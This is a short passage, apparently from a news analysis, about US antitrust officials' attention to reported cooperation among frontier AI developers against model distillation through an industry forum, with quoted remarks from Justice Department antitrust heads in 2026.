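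The challenge to Project Glasswing has so far come from commentators such as Singh. Officials have at least taken notice of the Forum. In April, Semafor (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026) asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the cooperation against distillation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly organised through the Forum. He declined to discuss the case but said of the AI industry, "it's certainly something that we monitor". By September Stanley Woodward was running the division, and he invited any frontier developer with a concern to a meeting.
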